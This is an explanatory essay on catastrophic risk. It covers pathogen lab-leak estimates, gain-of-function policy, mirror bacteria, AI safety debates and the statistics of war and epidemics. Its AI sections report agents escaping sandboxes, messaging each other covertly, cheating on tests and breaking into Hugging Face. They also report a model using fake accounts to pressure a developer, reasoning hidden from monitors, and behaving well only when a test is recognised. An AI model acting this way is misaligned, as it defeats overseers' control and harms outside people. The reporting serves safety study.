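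Estimates of the risk vary even more. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) used American accident records to estimate that about two infections occur for every 1,000 years that a level 3 laboratory operates. They assumed a 5–60% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these figures gives each laboratory a yearly chance of starting a pandemic of between one in 10,000 and about one in 1,000. Since they thought such a pandemic could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, each laboratory would cause at least 2,000 deaths a year on average.

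Ron Fouchier (2015), who led one of the ferret studies, calculated that his own laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. This rate is more than three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. Fouchier assigned a reduction in risk to each of his precautions, such as sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and quarantine after an exposure, and multiplied the reductions together. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of laboratories in general, many of which had weaker precautions.

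Fouchier was right that his laboratory was safer than average. But multiplying the reductions is valid only if the precautions fail independently, and a badly trained or exhausted worker can defeat several at once. The formula from Ord and colleagues also applies. Suppose Fouchier's reasoning has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and the true risk is one in 10,000 a year if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million a year, about 33,000 times his estimate.

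The higher estimate is also uncertain. It rests on a handful of infections, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may spread poorly among people. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that studied the question for the American government in 2016, mostly compared the risks of different experiments because it had too little data on human error to calculate absolute risks. Better accident reporting would help establish how often workers become infected, but it would reveal much less about how far an altered virus would spread.

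### American policy since May 2025

Concern about laboratory accidents grew after Covid-19, which some people attribute to a laboratory leak and others to infected animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy. The White House missed its deadline that September. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as saying there was no practical reason for the delay.

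The policy finally appeared in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and is meant, or substantially likely, to have any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe more harmful or contagious, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might have such an outcome, a new independent body must review it first. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Extending the ban to privately funded research would require further legislation.

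Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, so they could miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted one. The new definition avoids this problem but is much harder to apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, though he had long wanted stricter controls, told Science that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

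The projects suspended in 2025 suggest that the restrictions covered too much research. According to Huxiu's *Why New U.S. Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, NIH and other agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an escape would be very unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Cobb reported in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (August 2026) that suspended work would have to wait until agencies had issued detailed rules. The policy gives them 120 days to do so in one passage and 180 in another.

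### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once. But according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), scientists might be able to build one in the next 10 to 30 years.

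In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of the scientists had hoped to create them, and most had at first doubted that there was much danger. They argued that the immune system recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells use to identify an invader, and did not reliably provoke antibodies.

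Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the person. Animals and plants seem similarly vulnerable. In soil and water, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and repeatedly infect people, crops and wildlife.

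Adamala and colleagues did not think safeguards would solve the problem. Scientists could make the bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error might undo this, or someone could deliberately remove the safeguard. New antibiotics could protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean with them.

Several steps in this argument are uncertain. Mirror bacteria could not easily use much of the food in nature, because its molecules have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues accept this but think there are enough nutrients without handedness for the bacteria to grow. Parts of the immune system might also work better against mirror bacteria than these researchers expect. They say only that they "cannot rule out" the worst case, and Wildavsky complained that people can say this about almost anything new.

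The warning about mirror bacteria is still better supported than most warnings about imagined dangers. Experiments on mirror molecules support one of the main steps in its argument. Giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without them. Starting with a small trial would not limit the damage, because a single surviving cell could multiply. For these reasons, trial without error, the rule Wildavsky opposed, is reasonable here.

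Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that the biologist John Glass, one of the 38, said "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to forbid. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules. A looser rule might let someone get within a few steps of making a living mirror cell, while a stricter one could block useful drugs.

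The American policy of July 2026 classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which rules out federal funding for it. Huxiu reported in September that no government had passed a law against it and that scientists disagreed about a ban. A private or foreign laboratory could therefore still try to create them.

### Experiments in place of errors

Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how mirror molecules affect the immune system, which can be done without a mirror bacterium. Researchers can often study part of a feared disaster by using a harmless substitute.

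*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that examined the fear that AI chatbots could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. Chatbots had outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but that did not show whether a beginner could follow their advice in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that imitated parts of the process of making a dangerous virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

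Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the group without chatbots (6.6%) completed the three main tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the individual steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

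So few participants completed the main tasks that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial cannot show whether they could have made a virus on their own. It also did not test how much chatbots can help trained biologists, who are better at spotting wrong answers.

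The companies' filters for dangerous requests were switched off, so refusals do not explain why the chatbots helped so little. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with those to find out whether the result still holds.

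## Advanced AI systems

A chatbot does harm mostly through people who act on its answers, but AI agents take actions themselves. They write and run software, use websites and can work on one task for days, so their mistakes can hurt people who never used them.

AI companies have made their systems safer largely by trial and error. They release a model, the trained program behind a chatbot or an agent, and then correct the faults that appear. Supporters expect AI to become safer this way, as cars and aircraft did. Critics expect the method to work until the first time a system more powerful than humanity fails, because nobody could then correct it.

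### The case for learning by use

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version of trial and error "iterative deployment". It was more cautious in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months in case people misused it. Its statement *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company then expected AI to reach human level in one sudden step, which it could prepare for only by practising. It now expects a series of gradually stronger systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from using the current one.

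OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes safeguards the company developed after employees tried out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model was told to post its results only on the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its computer, then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It suspended access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to keep track of its instructions on long tasks and added a monitor that could interrupt it. The company then gave employees limited access again.

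Crawford supports learning from experience only up to a point. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he urges developers to look for AI's dangers early, including mundane ones such as an ordinary software bug, which could cause a disaster if AI were running power plants or financial markets. But he also fears that a regulator that demands proof of safety before approving anything could stall AI for decades, as he believes happened to nuclear power. He prefers the way American transport officials let companies introduce self-driving cars gradually.

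In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. They argue that an AI system's power depends on what people let it control, and that a company will want to see it do minor tasks reliably before trusting it with important ones. A system that badly misread its instructions would fail on the minor tasks.

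Narayanan and Kapoor, like Wildavsky, favour resilience. They consider building models that refuse harmful requests a weak defence, because the harm often depends on context. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a swindler, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. They would restrict what AI systems can do without permission, add automatic cut-offs and collect incident reports.

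The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such limits will last. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that competition will push companies to give AI more autonomy and to remove human supervisors who no longer contribute anything.

### The argument from a single critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject trial and error for the most powerful AI systems. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from the fact that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour earns high scores, rather than writing its aims into code. The trained model may therefore pursue something that merely coincided with high scores during training.

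Developers who notice this in a weak system can retrain it. A system able to overpower humanity would have reason to stop them, because it is less likely to achieve its aim, whatever that is, if people switch it off or change it. Developers would therefore have to rely on methods tested only on systems too weak to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair in flight. Probes are still lost, although engineers understand them far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI because, as Bostrom points out, nobody learns from a terminal failure.

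The disagreement depends partly on whether the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. If they do, developers can find and remove the causes while mistakes are still survivable. It also depends on how gradually capability grows, since small steps would make each new system only slightly more dangerous than a familiar one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual growth passes a point beyond which a system could win a conflict with humanity, and that developers may not recognise that point when they reach it.

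Argument alone may not settle whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger seriously, but *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) explains why it is hard to demonstrate. If people can describe a route to extinction in detail today, discovering it does not require superhuman intelligence. People who could describe one are sensibly reluctant to publish it. And an argument strong enough to convince everyone would probably lead them to prevent the disaster, so the prediction would not come true. Nobody has a calculation for AI like the one physicists could use to check whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

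### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking ability. They were supposed to work separately, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, without access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

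| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Security staff investigate an outage that the agents had caused, close some gaps and let testing resume |
| 8 July | Agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet |
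| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

OpenAI let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Within hours, they had found a way to cheat, but they wrongly concluded that the scoring system would reject it. The attack did not improve their scores.

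Some agents refused to take part. Another noted that the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead after a fellow agent told it to. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and nothing encouraged them to. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT made it more than 100 times less likely to attack other systems. The company says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it made this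 estimate already knowing what the monitor had to find.

The investigation was less independent than one by the NTSB. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Almost all their data came from a single week, and they did not evaluate the safeguards or the planned corrections. A commenter on the version of the report posted on LessWrong, an online forum, asked for the access and editorial freedom that American air crash investigators have.

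### Corrections, and another escape

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced the first large corrections. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It strengthened the sandboxes and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are now expected to stop the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

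About a month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains these models without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is better to discover such weaknesses through a deliberate attack than through an accident, and Morone and Woodhouse recommended the same approach for other dangerous technologies.

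In November OpenAI also introduced safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which OpenAI published during the September pause, called full safety cases an aspiration. It acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because unfamiliar behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. Nuclear engineers had a milder version of this problem when their risk assessments left out floods, which were a known hazard.

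Other companies had similar failures to learn from. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and announced on 30 July that it had found three cases in which a model broke into outside systems. A fourth case, from January, was found seven months later, in August, among records the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four cases, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was set up incorrectly.

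METR counted dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outside researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

Companies have mixed incentives to make these corrections, because a pause sets back the company that takes it and helps its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted to "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models, meaning that the models did things their developers did not intend. Anthropic said its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary. In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to change these incentives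 and strengthen the rules as experience accumulates.

### Corrections that hide the fault

Training an AI model to correct its faults can make the remaining ones harder to find, which does not happen when an engineer strengthens an aircraft window. Training rewards whatever earns a high score, so if it penalizes only the faults that people can see, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by making its faults less visible.

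Monitors like OpenAI's depend heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

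In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated its plan in its written reasoning, where a second model acting as a monitor could detect it. The researchers then added a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. This prevented some of the cheating, but with enough training the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it, and the monitor could no longer detect it. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to what models write in their reasoning.

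A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and some safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

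Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute replayed the situation, but their output also included more remarks about being in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 80% of tests. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5% and may report a fourfold improvement, although the model is as dangerous as before. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way until 2015, but engineers had programmed them to do so. An AI model can do this without anyone programming it to, so there may be nobody to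 hold responsible and no specific code to remove.

### Whether weak systems are a guide to strong ones

The July break-in had plenty of precedents. Programs have cheated on their tasks for years. About a decade ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The long-running model that posted its results in public had shown how persistence could lead an agent past its restrictions. The most important warning came about six weeks before the attack, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. People could have acted on it, just as they could have acted on the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island. The events of 2026 support the view that we can learn from experience how to prevent failures of this size.

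It also shows how a familiar fault can become dangerous as capability grows. Earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, so tests on them would have suggested that the barrier was adequate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI has only the power people give it looks weaker, since the agents obtained access that nobody had granted. However, ordinary product safeguards greatly reduced the behaviour, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

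In all of these incidents, people could still stop the system and change it. OpenAI could shut down the tests and lock away the model. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that could prevent this. Small failures in weaker systems can show that a model cheats or ignores limits, but not how a model would behave, or whether a correction would hold, if the model could prevent people from correcting it. This is because no model has been in that position.

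The evidence on gradual growth is also mixed. Neither company has reported anything like a single leap from harmless chatbot to uncontrollable machine. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Gradual growth helps only if people correct problems faster than the danger increases. In the Hugging Face case, 68 days passed between the first message and the decision to begin halting the tests. Nineteen days later, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities in the company's "Critical" category, but it kept much of the work on Astra on hold until it had moved that work to more secure systems.

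### Why the risk was low in mid-2026

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low. It had previously called this risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological requests that the company had missed for eleven months.

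METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block or censor the review, though METR says the company removed nothing.

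If METR is right, Anthropic's models in July were safe more because their capabilities were limited than because they had safeguards that would keep working in more capable models. Their record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of more capable successors.

The time available for learning may also shrink. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early-warning threshold. If AI does speed up research, stronger models will arrive faster, and developers will have less time to find and correct the faults in each one.

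## Fewer everyday deaths, and the risk of rare catastrophes

Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. That is an expected 800,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 800 million), about two-thirds as many as road crashes cause. But the chance of 80 years passing without the disaster is about 92% (0.999^80), so most people who lived with this risk all their lives would never see anyone die of it.

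Now suppose that road deaths fall from 1.2 million a year to 600,000, while the annual chance of the disaster doubles to 0.2%. Expected deaths from the two causes together rise from 2 million a year to 2.2 million, but the death statistics will probably show only that the roads are safer. At 0.2% a year, there is an 85% chance that 80 years would pass without the disaster. It would take about 1,500 years without one to rule out a risk that high by the usual 95% standard.

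Everyday life can therefore become safer while the world becomes more dangerous, and a lifetime of records could easily fail to show the added danger. Wars and epidemics offer the best chance of measuring such a change, because large ones have happened often enough to provide a historical record.

### Why averages from short records mislead

War deaths, like the costs of nuclear accidents, have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that a few extreme events dominate the total. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the wars between states since 1823 killed no more than 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. This makes the average of past wars a poor guide to future ones, whereas the average height of 1,000 people is a good guide to the average of the next 1,000, because nobody is a hundred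 times taller than anyone else.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagined Americans whose heights followed this kind of distribution but had the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would meet long runs of tiny people and think the average had settled, until a giant raised it.

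For wars with at least about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset found that the chance of a war killing more than *x* people is roughly proportional to *x*^−0.53. A war ten times as large is therefore about 3.4 times as rare. Since it also kills ten times as many people, each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the previous one. Most of the expected deaths come from wars so large that a short historical record will probably not contain one.

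Taken literally, this formula gives an infinite average, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used the world's population as an upper limit. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and scaled the deaths to today's population. Among conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people, the recorded average was 18 million deaths. Their fitted distribution implied a higher average, 37 million, because it allows for wars worse than any so far. That figure assumes the same pattern continues beyond the largest known wars, which nobody can check.

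### Whether war is declining

In 1858, decades before the two world wars, the historian Henry Buckle wrote that the steady decline of war "must be evident, even to the most hasty reader of European history". *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes his remark.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a much more careful case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). The Breakthrough Institute's *The Long Peace*, a summary of one of his talks, gives yearly war deaths of 524 per 100,000 people in societies without a state, 144 in twentieth-century Germany and 0.3 worldwide in the early twenty-first century. The only great powers to fight each other since 1945 are the United States and China, in Korea, and rich countries have stopped fighting each other. Pinker credits strong states, trade, democracy and international organisations, among other causes. *Battle death rate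 is declining*, from HumanProgress, a site that promotes this kind of optimism, reports that the world's battle death rate was 23 per 100,000 in 1953 and had fallen by about 95% by 2016.

Cirillo and Taleb objected that the peace has been too short to prove that war has declined. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, with very irregular gaps, so sixty years without one is unremarkable. But these figures aren't adjusted for population, and a larger population should have deadlier wars even if people are no more violent. *No peace in our time?*, a post on LessWrong, made this point and added that failing to prove a decline does not disprove it. In the adjusted figures, conflicts that killed the equivalent of 10 million people today came 52 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random, the chance of a gap of at least 70 years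 is about one in four, so a gap that long is only slight evidence of a change.

Clauset, a computer scientist, tested in 2018 whether large wars have become less frequent, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted the deadliest quarter as large, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories in which wars began on the same dates but had death tolls drawn at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. He concluded that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018).

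Clauset's test is biased toward chance as an explanation for the peace, because the quiet period can fall anywhere in the simulated history. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, there would have been only about a 10% chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years. But that calculation is biased against chance, because people chose 1939 as the dividing line after seeing what followed. Neither result is conclusive, since with so few large wars, even a real halving of their frequency would be hard to detect. Clauset accepts that his results rule out only a dramatic change.

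Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same collection of wars. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, and found that the pattern most likely changed in 1950. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars since Korea have killed a quarter as many people as earlier ones. The team is less sure of the date, which could also be 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reports that an earlier version of the analysis gave 1965.

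The Oslo team gets more data by using every war, but most of it concerns small and medium wars. Typical wars could have become less deadly while the chance of another world war stayed much the same.

The data are also seriously flawed because they include a war before the 1920s only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. They therefore contain no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and they leave out China's Taiping rebellion, which killed tens of millions of people. This makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hides part of any later decline. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel switched to a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and found that new wars became much rarer after 1950. They think the superpowers learned from the Korean War to keep their conflicts limited.

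The political scientist Tanisha Fazal pointed out that battle deaths can fall without any reduction in fighting, because surgeons now save many soldiers who would once have died. Spagat and colleagues reply that better medicine helps explain the decline in deaths, rather than being a reason to doubt it.

A decline may also reverse. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) found several changes in the pattern of war deaths over two centuries, including shifts around the world wars and near the end of the Cold War.

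None of these studies used data from after 2016. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, eight of them between states, both the highest numbers since its records begin in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine and 76,500 civilians whom armed groups or governments targeted directly, many of them in Sudan. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) gives a total of more than 255,000 from the same database. Battle deaths alone were about 1.9 per 100,000 people, still less than a tenth of the 1953 rate, although the two sources may count deaths slightly differently.

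The growing number of wars between states is worrying because any of them could become much larger. Clauset and colleagues found that wars since 1946 were about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as to become ten times less deadly. The largest civil wars tended to die down, but wars between states showed no such tendency.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied to Taleb that the long peace is a fact about the past and not a forecast. He added that the chance of war may have fallen while the damage from the worst imaginable war has grown. Cirillo and Taleb agree about the damage, noting that a modern war could reach Australia, which a war in ancient Italy could not have done. The evidence since 1950 favours a real decline in wars between states, but it is of very little use for estimating the chance of a third world war.

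### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles a record of large epidemics since 1600. It measures each epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. Intensity has a heavy tail, so extreme epidemics are more likely than a short record would suggest.

Unlike Clauset, Marani and colleagues allowed the risk to change over time. In a conference summary, they estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza had varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600. They put today's chance at about 0.25% a year, or one such epidemic every 400 years, which is at the bottom of that range. The risk of extreme natural epidemics therefore seems to have fallen along with everyday deaths from infection.

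The risk may rise again because new diseases pass to humans more often as people disturb more animal habitats. Marani's team estimated that the yearly chance of an extreme epidemic could as much as triple in the coming decades. A 0.25% yearly risk means an 18% chance of at least one such epidemic in 80 years, and tripling the yearly risk would raise that chance to 45%. The historical rate also cannot show how often people might release an engineered virus.

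The conference summary also estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur more than once every 12,000 years on average. No epidemic since 1600 killed close to that share of people, so the estimate depends entirely on extending the curve beyond the data.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Nobody is left to record an extinction, so every surviving civilisation has a history without one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people therefore underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. The same applies to events that often destroy all observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts.

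Imagine 100 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a giant impact. An impact wipes out a planet's inhabitants four times out of five. The 50 planets that escape keep their inhabitants, and so do 10 of the 50 that are hit. Only 10 of the 60 surviving civilisations, or 17%, will find a crater, although the true chance of an impact was 50%.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not bias what people should conclude from their history. The disagreement is partly about whether people can treat their own survival as evidence. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet without a crater want to know whether the chance of an impact was 10% or 50%. Of the 100 planets, 90 would have inhabitants and no crater if the chance was 10%, but only 50 would if it was 50%. Their survival and the missing crater together therefore favour the lower risk by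 90 to 50. If they consider only inhabited planets, the proportions without a crater are 98% and 83%, which is much weaker evidence for the lower risk.

Thomas has the stronger case, because survival is more likely when the risk is low. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty expert marksmen miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Scientists can also look for evidence that does not depend on survival, such as craters on the Moon from asteroid impacts that killed nobody.

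The selection effect is weak for disasters that leave most people alive. If a catastrophe had killed a tenth of humanity in the past 80 years, the survivors would know about it.

### Whether technology is raising the risk

Bostrom argued in 2002 that, apart from asteroid and comet impacts, there were probably no significant existential risks until the middle of the twentieth century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord used humanity's survival so far to set an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. At the 95% confidence level, humanity's survival rules out a natural risk above about 0.15% a century. Ord also considered how long related species had lasted, and estimated the natural risk at one in 10,000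 a century.

He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, almost all of it from human activity. His estimates were one in 10 for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

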